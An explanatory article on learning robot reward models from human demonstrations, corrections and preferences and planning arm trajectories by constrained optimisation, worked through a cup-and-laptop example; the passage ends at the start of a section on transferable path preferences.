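# Turning a learned reward model into a robot trajectory by constrained optimisation, and how it copes with objectives the robot was not taught

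## What the robot is taught, what it must produce and how the result is scored

Reward learning lets a robot do a task that nobody has written out as a program. A person shows the robot what to do, corrects it or judges its attempts, and software uses this teaching to fit a reward function, which gives good motions high scores and bad motions low ones. The robot then searches for a motion that scores well. Researchers call the version that starts from example motions inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that someone has already written and finds behaviour that scores well.

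*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies the idea to robot arms that work within reach of people. The method trains a reward on whatever mix of demonstrations, corrections and preferences the person offers. It then uses constrained optimisation to find the highest-scoring motion among those that meet fixed conditions, such as where the arm starts and stops. It avoids reinforcement learning for this step because learning by trial and error is slow and may be unsafe near a person. In one test task, the arm carries a cup of coffee to a goal without passing over a laptop. Planning such a motion is fairly routine once the reward is right, but problems arise when the person wants something that the teaching did not cover.

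### States, trajectories and rewards

A state is a snapshot of the scene. For Mehta and Losey it holds the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through from start to finish, ξ = (s₀, s₁, …, s_H). A reward model r gives each state a number, and the trajectory's score is the sum of those numbers:

R(ξ) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_H)

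Because the score is a sum over states, a trajectory that holds the cup over the laptop for ten states is penalised ten times as much as one that holds it there for a single state. Some papers use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and have the robot minimise it.

Most of the older work builds the reward from features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a motion that a person may care about. For a coffee-carrying arm, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use four: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the human and how upright the cup is. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

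r(s) = θ · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is the list of weights. An engineer supplies φ in advance, so the robot only has to learn θ, which is often a handful of numbers.

A neural reward replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that reads the state directly, so nobody has to list the features beforehand. The drawback is that several different rewards can fit the same demonstration. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the same laptop. If a person guides the cup around it once, a network could fit that motion by rewarding distance from the laptop, but it could equally well reward an upright cup, or curved paths in general. The robot needs more, and more varied, teaching to tell these explanations apart. The two approaches can be partly combined, since Mehta and Losey's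 network can take any known features as extra inputs alongside the raw state.

### The cup and the laptop

A reduced version of the cup task makes all this concrete. Seen from above, with distances in metres, the cup starts at (0, 0) and must end at (1, 0). The laptop sits at (0.5, 0), squarely on the straight line between them. The trajectory has only three states, and the planner chooses one number, the sideways distance h of the middle state:

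(0, 0) → (0.5, h) → (1, 0)

The person cares about two things. They want little wasted movement, and they want the cup to stay clear of the laptop. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write both as features: the sum of squared velocities along the path, and a penalty that grows as the cup moves inside a circle around the laptop and is zero outside it. With a time step of one, the squared velocities are squared step lengths. Each of the two steps contributes 0.25 + h², which makes 0.5 + 2h² in total. The circle has a radius of 0.4 m. The start and the goal are 0.5 m from the laptop, so only the middle state can incur the penalty. With a weight of 1.2 on that penalty, the person's true reward is

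true reward = −(0.5 + 2h²) − 1.2 · max(0, 0.4 − |h|)

"True" here means what the person actually wants, which the robot can only estimate.

| Sideways distance h (m) | Movement term | Laptop term | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.52 | −0.36 | −0.88 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.02 |
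| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The best paths are h = 0.3 and its mirror image on the other side of the laptop, h = −0.3, which both score −0.80. Neither leaves the circle entirely, because the extra movement needed for the last 10 cm of clearance would lower the score more than the reduced penalty would raise it.

The last column gives regret, the usual measure of a robot's choice. Regret is the true reward of the best trajectory minus the true reward of the one the robot chose, so zero is perfect and larger is worse. If the robot's reward has no laptop feature, it scores only movement, and the straight path scores highest at −0.50. The robot therefore goes straight over the laptop, where the true reward is −0.98, and its regret is −0.80 − (−0.98) = 0.18. Excess caution also increases regret. A robot that swings out to half a metre has a regret of 0.20, slightly worse than one that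 ignores the laptop.

Regret has no natural unit, because multiplying the true reward by ten also multiplies every regret by ten. Regrets from different tasks therefore can't be compared directly. Calculating regret also requires knowing the true reward. Mehta and Losey know it because they test with a simulated human whose reward they chose. With real people the true reward is hidden, so Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses indirect tests, such as whether the person's intended goal can be identified from the learned values.

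### Demonstrations, corrections and preferences

Mehta and Losey's arm accepts three kinds of teaching. In a demonstration, the person takes hold of the arm and guides it through the whole task. In a correction, the robot moves by itself and the person pushes, pulls or twists it to change part of the motion; the data are the robot's original path and the snippet the person put in its place. For a preference, the robot performs two or more trajectories and the person ranks them from best to worst.

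*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options, so one reward model can learn from all three. Someone who answers a comparison picks from the trajectories shown. Someone who demonstrates picks implicitly from every trajectory they could have performed, and someone who corrects picks from every push they could have given. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the implicit options, and that a designer who guesses them wrongly will draw the wrong conclusions about the reward.

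What a robot learns from a correction depends on which motions the correction is assumed to beat. Suppose the robot sets off straight for the goal and the person nudges the cup out to h = 0.2, decides that will do, and lets go. Mehta and Losey's training assumes that the corrected snippet beats both the original and slightly altered versions of itself. Wang assumes only that it beats the original, because a correction may be an acceptable recovery rather than the motion the person would have liked best. By the true reward above, h = 0.25 scores −0.805 and h = 0.2 scores −0.82, so Mehta and Losey's assumption teaches the robot something false in this case and Wang's does not. Wang's assumption extracts less from each push, so Wang also uses the moments before the person stepped in. In 876 corrections from 120 users, that timing was a strong guide to when a person would intervene.

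The purpose of a push is also ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person may have meant only one of these.

People make mistakes too, and reward learning needs some account of how. The standard one is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better motions more often than worse ones, but not always. In symbols, the probability of choosing a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward,

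P(ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / (the sum of exp(β · R(ξ′)) over all the options ξ′)

where β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best. Offer someone the straight path and the path with h = 0.3, which differ by 0.18 in true reward. With β = 1 they choose the better one about 54% of the time, hardly more than a coin toss. With β = 10 the figure is about 86%. Doubling every reward while halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, which is why Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector before they compare values of β.

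The formula assumes that errors fall randomly around the best choice, but real errors often lean one way. For example, a person with a stiff shoulder may pass the laptop too closely every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a way to model such systematic errors, warns that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when their reward is known has no chance of recovering the reward from the behaviour. The proposed model predicted people's behaviour better, but the paper tested it only on prediction and collaboration and left reward learning to future work.

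### New starts, new goals and new objectives

A copied motion works for only one problem, so if someone moves the goal, the arm still heads for the old one. A reward describes what made the motion good, so the planner can use it to find a suitable new motion when the start or goal changes.

This advantage has limits because demonstrations rarely single out one reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many rewards fit examples from a single environment equally well but can differ in other environments. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a learned reward has the same best behaviour as the true one in a given environment, it still does from any other starting point. This is not guaranteed if the dynamics change, so that the same command moves the arm differently. According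 to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how models learn people's travel choices, a learned reward applies to new destinations only if the relevant part of the reward stays the same when the destination changes.

A new objective is something the person wants that earlier teaching did not cover. A new goal position does not count, because the person's preferences stay the same. New objectives can arise in several ways, and each needs its own fix.

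The reward may lack a feature for the objective a person has in mind. In an example from Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot's reward covers efficiency, height above the table and distance to the laptop, and a person demonstrates keeping the cup away from their own body. No setting of the three weights can express that preference, so further demonstrations don't help. Mehta and Losey create the same situation deliberately by giving the competing methods the distance to the goal but not the distance to the laptop. A network that takes the raw state as input avoids this problem, because the state includes the laptop's position. But if nothing in the state indicates that an object is fragile, the network cannot learn to reward gentle handling of fragile objects in particular.

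In other cases the robot has the feature, but the demonstrations reveal little about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions, and whose demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances. The person cares about the laptop but had too much to attend to at once. The paper gives each feature its own reliability, β_i, which appears in the noisy-rationality formula only in the product β_i · θ_i. A feature the person ignored on purpose (θ_i near zero) and one they neglected by accident (β_i near zero) therefore produce the same demonstrations, and no analysis of those demonstrations alone can tell them apart. In the cup example, a robot that learns a laptop weight of zero goes straight and has a regret of 0.18, the same as a robot with no laptop feature. If it learns half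 the true weight, 0.6 instead of 1.2, it passes at h = 0.15 and its regret is 0.045. The motion looks much the same whether the feature is absent or its weight is wrong, but more demonstrations can correct a wrong weight and can't add a missing feature.

Finally, the person's wish may stay the same while the objects or the context change. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has watched someone keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot may have learned to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. A tablet on the table would reveal the difference. The paper separates this from a subtler failure, in which the robot learned the right preference for the objects it was trained on but the reward returns arbitrary values for a new object.

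Context can do the same without any new object. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that a person's preference for safety over speed stays the same while circumstances change how much each feature matters. For example, distance to a stove is irrelevant when the stove is cold, and the tilt of a cup matters more when the cup is full. Their simulated robots have stove heat and cup fullness in the state, so a network could in principle learn the connection. Without those two numbers, the problem would be a missing feature. In the running example, if the cup is empty, the person no longer minds it passing over the laptop. The true reward then has no penalty for doing so, and the straight path is best at −0.50. The detour to h = 0.3, which was best for a full cup, now scores −0.68, a regret of 0.18.

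## Training the reward model from demonstrations, corrections and preferences

In a real task, unlike the cup example, the robot isn't given a formula for the reward, so it has to estimate one from the person's teaching. Mehta and Losey convert demonstrations, corrections and preferences into pairs of motions, one of which should score higher than the other. They assume that a motion the person gives is better than similar motions the person could have given instead. If someone guides the cup around the laptop, keeping it 0.3 m away, the reward model should score that path above slightly altered copies of it.

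### Making motions to compare with

The person supplies only the better motion in each pair. The software makes the worse one by bending the person's trajectory ξ:

ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

λ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, one for each point on the trajectory. M is a fixed matrix that spreads each number over the neighbouring points. Each new λ gives a new variation ξ̂.

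Adding λ directly would make each point jump about on its own. A network could learn to reject the resulting jagged paths without learning anything about laptops. Mehta and Losey therefore choose M so that the variations are smooth. They start from a matrix A that turns a list of positions into a list of accelerations (the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one) and set

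M = (AᵀA)⁻¹

Suppose a path has three movable points between a fixed start and a fixed goal, and λ pushes only the middle one, by 1. M turns this push into a smooth bump that shifts the points by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. If we scale the bump up so that the middle point moves by 1, its squared accelerations add up to about 1.4, the lowest total for any shape that moves the middle point that far. Moving the middle point alone gives 6. Jeon and colleagues use the same construction to interpret corrections. A push at one moment bends the rest of the path smoothly, which gives the robot a whole trajectory to evaluate.

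The designer chooses the size of λ, which determines how far the variations stray. In the cup example, paths 0.05 m to either side of the best one both have a true reward of −0.805, compared with −0.80 for the best path. The person would hardly care about the difference, but both paths are treated as worse in training. Larger variations are more clearly worse, but the network learns less about fine detail from them.

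### From one comparison to a loss

The network scores both motions, and a formula turns the scores into the probability that the person's motion is the better one:

P(ξ beats ξ̂) = exp(R(ξ)) / (exp(R(ξ)) + exp(R(ξ̂)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1. Suppose the person demonstrates the path with h = 0.3, and the alternative is the straight path over the laptop. If the network gives them their true scores of −0.80 and −0.98, then

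P = 0.449 / (0.449 + 0.375) = 0.545

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln P, which is 0.61 here and would be 0.69 if the network scored the two paths equally. Each training step raises the score of the person's path and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − P. This factor is 0.455 here but only 0.01 for a pair that the network already gets right with 99% confidence, so the pairs it gets wrong change it most.

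The scores in this example were exactly right, but training would still push them further apart. The loss treats the person's motion as the certain winner, so a wider gap always reduces the loss. The order of the learned scores is therefore more meaningful than the size of the gaps between them. To stop the scores from growing without limit, Mehta and Losey pass the network's output through tanh, which keeps the reward for each state between −1 and +1, and so the score of a three-state trajectory between −3 and +3.

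### One loss for three kinds of teaching

For each demonstration ξ_d, the loss averages over many variations of the whole motion:

L_D = −Σ [average over ξ̂_d of ln P(ξ_d beats ξ̂_d)]

For a correction, only the part that the person changed counts. The person's snippet ξ_c should beat ξ_r, the part of the robot's path that it replaced, and it should also beat variations of itself:

L_C = −Σ [ln P(ξ_c beats ξ_r) + average over ξ̂_c of ln P(ξ_c beats ξ̂_c)]

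A ranking contributes one term for every pair in which the person placed ξ_i above ξ_j:

L_Q = −Σ ln P(ξ_i beats ξ_j)

This last loss includes no variations, because the person may have been choosing between two bad motions. Ranking four motions gives six pairs, so it provides more information than picking a single favourite. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues found that ranking three motions taught a robot as much as picking the best of five.

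The complete loss is the sum of the three:

L = L_D + L_C + L_Q

The balance between demonstrations, corrections and preferences depends on how many comparisons the software draws from each. It can draw any number from one demonstration by generating variations of it, but a choice between two motions gives only one. Unless these numbers are fixed, demonstrations could easily outweigh the other two. Mehta and Losey give all three equal importance in their experiments.

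Mehta and Losey's correction loss ignores the run-up to a correction, which Wang uses. Wang tried two guesses about how the person judges the robot's behaviour during the run-up, either that it gets steadily worse or that it improves to a peak and then gets worse. Either guess gives pairs of moments in which one should score higher than the other. Models that learned from the corrected motion instead of the run-up were particularly good at identifying the person's goal. Wang also averages the scores within a snippet, whereas Mehta and Losey add them up. With a sum, a correction that takes longer than the original can score higher or lower simply because of its length.

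Mehta and Losey found that a simulated seven-joint arm learned better from a mix of demonstrations, corrections and preferences than from only one or two of these. Each of 15 simulated people gave the arm six inputs, and two of each kind led to lower regret than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Six corrections also beat six demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot retraining between corrections, whereas it received all the demonstrations before it trained at all. The simulated people aimed to maximise a known reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about teachers who make systematic mistakes.

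### Three networks in place of one

Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Each network has two hidden layers, and the robot uses the average of the three outputs as its reward. After every demonstration, correction or ranking, the software makes new variations of the stored motions and retrains all three networks.

Disagreement between the three networks gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The networks should agree on which of two motions is better where the data make this clear, and may disagree elsewhere because each generalises differently. Agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because all three learn from the same comparisons and can make the same mistake.

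Ensembles also take a lot of computation to run. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep one network and track uncertainty along a few directions in which its weights can vary. Each new answer updates that uncertainty directly, without retraining several models on all the data so far. On standard simulated control benchmarks, their method learned at least as much per question as the alternatives, including ensembles, and ran much faster.

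### The older route: weights on a given list of features

If an engineer supplies the list of features, the software can replace the ensemble with a belief, which is a probability for every possible setting of the weights, and update it with Bayes' rule after each input. Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational choice, does this for any mix of teaching inputs. It calculates the likelihood of each input under a given reward, using a separate β for each kind of input, and multiplies the likelihoods together.

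In the cup example, suppose the robot thinks the weight on the laptop penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. It shows the person the straight path and the path with h = 0.3, and the person picks the detour. With β = 1, a person whose weight is 1.2 makes that choice 54.5% of the time, as calculated above, and one whose weight is 0 makes it 45.5% of the time. The answer therefore raises the probability of the 1.2 weight from 50% to 54.5%. If the robot assumes the person is more reliable, with β = 10, the same answer raises it to 86%.

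Palan and colleagues introduced DemPref, which builds this kind of belief in two stages. It forms a rough belief from demonstrations, then refines it with answers to questions about pairs of motions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further, setting β at 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, which treats demonstrations as much noisier evidence. One demonstration and 10 questions produced weights as accurate as those from 20 questions alone on an arm-reaching task, 30 on a driving task and 35 on a spacecraft-landing task.

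More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm-reaching task, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one. Good demonstrations are harder to give on that task, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. In a study by Palan and colleagues, 15 people taught a real arm from a keyboard, and many struggled to control it. They preferred the robot trained on one demonstration and 15 questions to the one trained on five demonstrations. But they did not find answering questions easier than giving demonstrations, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

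Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the robot chose which kind of input to request and arrived at the same order. Mehta and Losey use this order by default, but the person can give any kind of teaching at any time.

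The Bayesian route assumes that the person cares only about the listed features. It treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, so the exact probability requires a sum over all of them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that this is hard to compute when there are very many possible behaviours and the reward isn't linear. DemPref leaves the sum out of its formula for the first belief. Mehta and Losey make no assumption about which features matter, and they use a few nearby variations instead of the sum. They do assume that each demonstration or correction is better than those variations.

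Both routes rely on people's errors averaging out. Mehta and Losey describe a case where the errors wouldn't average out, because the person can't reach the far side of a table and every demonstration stops short of the goal. That person could still watch two complete motions and say which is better. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could use such differences to work out which kinds of teaching to trust, but they leave this to future work.

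### Choosing which motions to ask about

A choice between two motions carries at most one bit of information, so it matters which two the robot shows. Mehta and Losey use a measure called information gain, which comes from Bıyık and colleagues. For two motions it works out as

gain = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probability)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty the person would have when answering, if the models are right about how people choose. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict and the person can easily give.

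| Three models' probabilities that the first motion is better | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row each model is confident but one disagrees, so the person's answer will be evidence against at least one of them. In the middle row the models agree, so the answer would not help to choose between them. In the bottom row neither the robot nor the person can tell which answer the person would give, so the answer would be noise.

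DemPref originally used a different measure, volume removal, which scores a question only by how hard its answer is for the robot to predict. By that measure, the bottom row is the best question of the three. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same motion twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score. They also describe a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their user studies, people answered 15 questions of each type without knowing which method had produced them, and found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks: driving, tossing an object and moving a real arm.

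Information gain also depends on the person's reliability, β. In the cup example with two possible laptop weights, asking the person to compare the straight path with the detour gives about 0.41 bits if β = 10, but only 0.006 bits if β = 1. The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, for example to account for the person's time, and the robot stops when no question meets its minimum.

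Mehta and Losey tested the measure on 500 simulated people, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. Robots that chose questions by information gain ended with lower regret than those that asked at random, and both did better than robots that had only the demonstration. But an ensemble of three models is a small sample. The robot gains the most information, 0.92 bits, from a question on which two models are certain of one answer and the third is certain of the other. If all three are wrong in the same way, the gain is zero, so the robot has no reason to ask.

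### Questions that also show good motions

Late in teaching, choosing questions by information gain may make the person think the robot isn't learning, even though its estimate of their reward keeps improving. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Information gain favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. The robot therefore shows motions that score about the same under its current estimate but are otherwise as different as possible. The features of these motions roughly cancel out, so their scores are close to zero. As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, the true reward of these motions also approaches zero, so the person sees only mediocre motions.

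Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on a standard search method, CMA-ES. The software keeps a bell curve over possible motions, centred on its best guess, and draws many samples from it. It sorts the samples into as many clusters as there are motions to show, then shows the motion at the centre of each cluster, which keeps the motions distinct. After the person ranks them, the software updates its estimate of the weights. It also moves the bell curve towards the highly ranked motions, so that the motions it shows improve over time, and widens the curve in promising directions.

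One hundred simulated people each ranked four motions 30 times. The table compares how well the learned weights matched the true ones, averaged over the session, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Number of features | Match, information gain | Match, CMA-ES-IG | Time per question, information gain | Time per question, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 418 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 805 ms | 3.9 ms |
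| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 2,287 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 6,256 ms | 5.3 ms |

Information gain learns the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when there are few features, as in the cup task, but CMA-ES-IG showed motions with higher true rewards for every number of features. Dennler and colleagues also ran four simulated robot tasks with four features each, and report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 worse than the alternatives. However, their averages for one of those tasks, choosing a robot's voice, differ by 0.05, with a match of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

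The main evidence for CMA-ES-IG is how people experienced teaching with it. Fourteen people taught an arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small social robot to make expressive gestures. They rated CMA-ES-IG as adapting to them more than either plain information gain or plain CMA-ES, and most often preferred it overall. They found its motions easier to rank than those of plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than those of information gain. The participants were university students, and the motions came from sets the researchers had prepared in advance. The method also needs a feature description of each motion, so it can't be used directly with a network like Mehta and Losey's. But Mehta and Losey also choose their questions only to maximise information, which doesn't ensure that the motions they show are good.

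Other work tries to make the questions clearer. One of Palan and colleagues' participants found it tricky to tell what a comparison was about. Merker and colleagues therefore begin each set of questions with a sentence naming the feature that the demonstrations left unclear. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the scene as well as the motions. Participants in its user study found the resulting questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding.

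### Motions far from the person's own

A demonstration affects the loss only through comparisons with bent copies of itself. Suppose the person guides the cup past the laptop at h = 0.3 and the copies range from 0.2 to 0.4. No comparison then involves the straight path, a path 0.6 m out or any path on the other side of the laptop. The network could score any of these above the demonstration without increasing the loss, and their scores depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Corrections and preferences help because they add motions the robot made, which may be far from the person's own, but they still cover only the motions the robot has shown.

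Brown and colleagues make this criticism directly, arguing that comparing a demonstration only with its neighbours ignores the fact that it is also better than most other possible trajectories. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks demonstrations above everything the robot has done so far, and repeats the ranking as the robot's behaviour changes. In four simulated environments, it did better than two other ways of combining demonstrations and preferences, but Mehta and Losey's method was not one of them. LEOPARD also trains the robot by reinforcement learning between rounds, which involves the trial and error that Mehta and Losey want to avoid near people.

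The planner can choose any trajectory that meets its fixed conditions, including ones that no comparison covered. The tanh function caps each state's score at +1, but a bad state can still mistakenly score as high as a good one. Averaging the three networks' scores lowers a mistaken score only if the networks don't all make the same mistake.

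## Writing the constrained optimisation problem

Once the reward model is trained, the robot can score any trajectory, but it still has to find a good one to follow. Mehta and Losey write this search as an optimisation problem:

maximise the sum, over every state s in ξ, of r₁(s) + r₂(s) + r₃(s)

subject to s₀ = the arm's starting position and s_H = the goal

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three networks. Adding their scores selects the same trajectory as averaging them, because the sum is three times the average. The two conditions in the second line are hard constraints, so the planner rejects any trajectory that breaks either one, however well it scores.

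The start is the arm's current position. If the goal is unknown, or the task has none, Mehta and Losey drop the goal condition, and the reward alone must guide the arm to the right place. The reward in the cup example would fail at this. Without a goal condition, the best plan is to leave the cup at (0, 0) for all three states, which scores 0 because the cup never moves and never enters the circle around the laptop. The best path to the goal scores −0.80. In their user study, Mehta and Losey asked participants to mark the goal before each interaction.

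### What the planner chooses

The planner can choose only the arm's joint positions in a state, and these chosen positions are called waypoints. If a seven-joint arm takes 20 steps, its trajectory has 21 states. The start and the goal are given, so the planner has to choose 19 × 7 = 133 numbers. In the cup example, it chooses only one number, h.

People care about where the cup is, while the planner works with joint angles. The arm's kinematics, the geometry of its links and joints, connects the two. For an arm with two joints that moves flat over a table, the cup's position is

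x = L₁ cos q₁ + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂)

y = L₁ sin q₁ + L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the joint angles and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two links. A seven-joint arm has longer formulas of the same kind. It can also hold the cup in one place with many different sets of joint angles, so the planner has to choose among them too.

The problem above doesn't limit how far the arm moves between one state and the next. This matters because the networks score each state separately. If a state contains positions but no velocities, the highest-scoring plan is to jump to the best position, stay there and jump to the goal at the last step. The movement term in the cup example discourages such jumps by comparing each state with the next, which a network that reads one state at a time can't do. A speed limit rules them out directly. Mehta and Losey suggest speed and workspace limits as additions that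 a designer could make. An engineer would probably want at least these four:

| Limit | Condition | What the planner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | each joint angle stays between its minimum and maximum | the arm's mechanical stops |
| Speed | no joint turns more than v_max · Δt in one step | a safe top speed, v_max, and the length of a step, Δt |
| Collision | every part of the arm and its load stays at least d from each obstacle | the shape and position of each obstacle |
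| Workspace | the gripper stays inside a given box | where people will be |

If the planner checks these conditions only at the waypoints, the arm can still break them in between. In the cup example, the path with h = 0.4 keeps every state at least 0.4 m from the laptop, but the straight line from the start to the middle state passes 0.31 m from it. Adding waypoints reduces this error but makes the problem larger. The controller that follows the plan adds its own error. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) ran simulated robots through mazes using a planner given the exact locations of the forbidden areas. The robots still spent up to 6% of their time inside those areas because the controller cut corners.

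### Why optimise instead of using reinforcement learning

Several earlier methods use reinforcement learning to train the robot on the learned reward. Mehta and Losey avoid this because trial and error is slow and risky beside a person. Their planner evaluates candidate motions computationally, and the arm performs only the one it selects. The wait between teaching and seeing the result is also shorter. In their user study, teaching took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for the two methods that used reinforcement learning.

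In return, the planner needs a model of the arm's kinematics, which is usually easy to get, and of where everything else is, which can be harder. If the task involves pushing or pouring objects, the model also has to predict how they respond. Reinforcement learning can discover these effects by trial and error. It also produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for any state, whereas a planner produces one trajectory and has to solve the problem again if someone moves the laptop.

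Safety is a reason to choose planning only when the alternative is trial and error on the real arm. An engineer with a model good enough for planning could also use it to train the robot in simulation, with nobody nearby. The stronger argument for planning is therefore speed, since the robot can replan after every correction without a new round of training.

Errors in the model weaken the hard constraints as well. If a camera places the laptop 10 cm further from the path than it is, a plan computed to keep 0.4 m of clearance will keep only 0.3 m.

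### Reward term or hard constraint

Most requirements can enter the problem as either a reward term or a hard constraint. If "keep the cup away from the laptop" is a reward term, the planner will give up some clearance when doing so gains enough reward elsewhere. If it is a hard constraint, the planner can't violate it for any amount of reward.

Suppose a shelf and the person's own seat restrict the cup to values of h between 0 and 0.2. The best path overall, h = 0.3, is now out of reach. The best remaining path is h = 0.2, which scores −0.82 instead of −0.80. For h between 0 and 0.4, the true reward works out as

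−0.98 + 1.2h − 2h²

and its slope is 1.2 − 4h. At h = 0.2 the slope is 0.4, so the reward is still rising when the cup reaches the limit. This number is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best score would improve if the limit moved. Moving the shelf back by one centimetre would gain about 0.004. The other limit, h ≥ 0, has a multiplier of zero, because the best path doesn't touch it and moving it slightly would change nothing. Multipliers therefore tell an engineer which limits are costing the most.

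Now suppose the shelf is gone and an engineer wants the full 0.4 m of clearance. With a hard constraint and a reward that covers only movement, the planner chooses h = 0.4. With a penalty of w · max(0, 0.4 − |h|), the result depends on w. Each extra metre of clearance reduces the penalty by w, while the movement cost rises at a rate of 4h. The two balance at h = w/4, so the cup gets the full clearance only if w is at least 1.6. A weight of 1.2 gives h = 0.3, the person's preferred path from the first section. The threshold of 1.6 equals the multiplier of the hard constraint, which is the rate at which the movement cost would fall if the robot gave up clearance at h = 0.4.

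A penalty that is just large enough in one situation may not be in another:

| Situation | Path with a penalty of weight 1.6 | Path with a hard constraint of 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | h = 0.4 | h = 0.4 |
| Movement costs twice as much | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 |
| Shelf limits h to 0.2 | h = 0.2 | no path satisfies both limits |

In the last row, the hard constraint leaves the planner without a solution, while the penalty still produces a usable compromise. This is the main practical drawback of hard constraints. They can also be too strict. When the cup is empty, the constraint still forces a detour, with a regret of 0.32. A person could gradually teach the robot a smaller penalty by pushing the arm towards the laptop, but teaching cannot change a limit that the designer has fixed.

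*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an expert's behaviour does not reveal whether a place is banned or only penalised. The shortest route passes through the place and earns a reward of 10. The next shortest avoids it and earns 9, and the expert always takes that one. Either a ban on the place or a penalty of, say, 1.5 for visiting it would explain the choice. In a new environment the detour earns only 8, while the shortest route still earns 10, or 8.5 after the penalty. A robot that learned the penalty therefore takes the shortest route, while a robot that learned the ban still takes the detour.

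Hard constraints suit conditions that must hold whoever is teaching, such as not hitting a person, while matters of taste can be left to the reward. Mehta and Losey warn that without limits set by the designer they cannot guarantee that the robot will behave safely around people. For example, its arm might swing towards the person or run into the table. Hard limits rule out the worst motions even where the learned reward is wrong about them, but only if the designer anticipated those motions.

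### Path preferences that carry over to new scenes

In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) taught a seven-joint arm how people like an object to be carried past an obstacle. They made the start, the goal and the edges of the workspace hard constraints, but collision avoidance a reward term.

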